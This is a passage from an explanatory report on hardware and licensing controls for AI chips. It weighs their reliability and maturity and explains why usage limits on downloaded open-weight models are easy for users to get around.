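Supporters reply that hardware controls are already common. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that iPhones block unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. O'Gara and colleagues propose publishing the mechanism's design so that buyers can inspect it, exempting gaming cards, and requiring several countries to approve any change. Enforcing a rule inside the chip could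 also reveal less about the chip's owner than sending reports to a government.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing more exports to less trusted countries if the chips have certified security features, so adding them might also gain a chipmaker customers. This is unlikely to reassure critics such as struct (2024), who compares the whole approach to digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films they have bought.

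The replies deal better with spying than with reliability. If Intel's licence server fails, customers can't unlock new features but their processors keep working, whereas a failure at the licence office for AI chips could stop whole data centres. Owners could keep licences in reserve, as Petrie suggests, but a stolen chip would then keep working until its reserve ran out. A month's supply would probably cover any ordinary breakdown, but stopping someone in an emergency could then take up to a month. Destructive tamper sensors add to the reliability problem, because a false alarm would ruin a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars.

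How much of this is available varies a great deal:

| Stage | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| In use | Signed firmware and rollback protection; Intel's paid feature licences; Nvidia's location tracking |
| Demonstrated | Delay-based location checks on H100 chips |
| Proposed | Offline licensing of AI chips; flexHEG enclosures |

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware team could build a proof of concept for offline licensing in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that protection in new hardware would take two to four years. Petrie made these rough guesses without access to the chips' internal designs. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on licensing AI chips as "nascent".

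### Usage limits on downloaded models

A chip's meter can't identify which model the chip is running, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sell, say, a thousand uses of a model that customers run on their own computers. The difficulty is clearest with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the *weights*, the billions of numbers that a model learned in training, for anyone to download.

Running the model means doing arithmetic with its weights, which any suitable program can do. A developer could supply a program that counts each answer and stops at a thousand. But the user controls his own computer, so he could reset the count or load the weights into one of the many free programs that don't count answers. Switching programs is easier, and no improvement to the counter would prevent it.

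Encrypting the weights only delays copying. The program has to decrypt them to use them, and on ordinary hardware the user can then copy them from memory and run the model without the program. One-time programs avoid this only by using special hardware that normal computers lack.

Los (2021), in *Storing data that is updated regularly on a client machine securely*, addresses the related problem of billing for software by use when it runs offline. His method makes the usage record harder to alter and gives the vendor ways to detect tampering. That may be enough for a business customer who has signed a contract and expects an audit, but someone who downloads a model anonymously has signed no contract and never has to show anyone the record.

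A developer could release the weights only in encrypted form, for processors that decrypt them inside an enclave and keep a protected count there. The limit would then be as strong as the enclave, but the model would no longer be open in the usual sense, since nobody could inspect the weights or modify them freely. Also, if one person extracted the weights and published them, everyone else could run the model without a counter. By contrast, breaking the meter on an AI chip removes the limit from only that chip, because hardware can't be copied over the internet.
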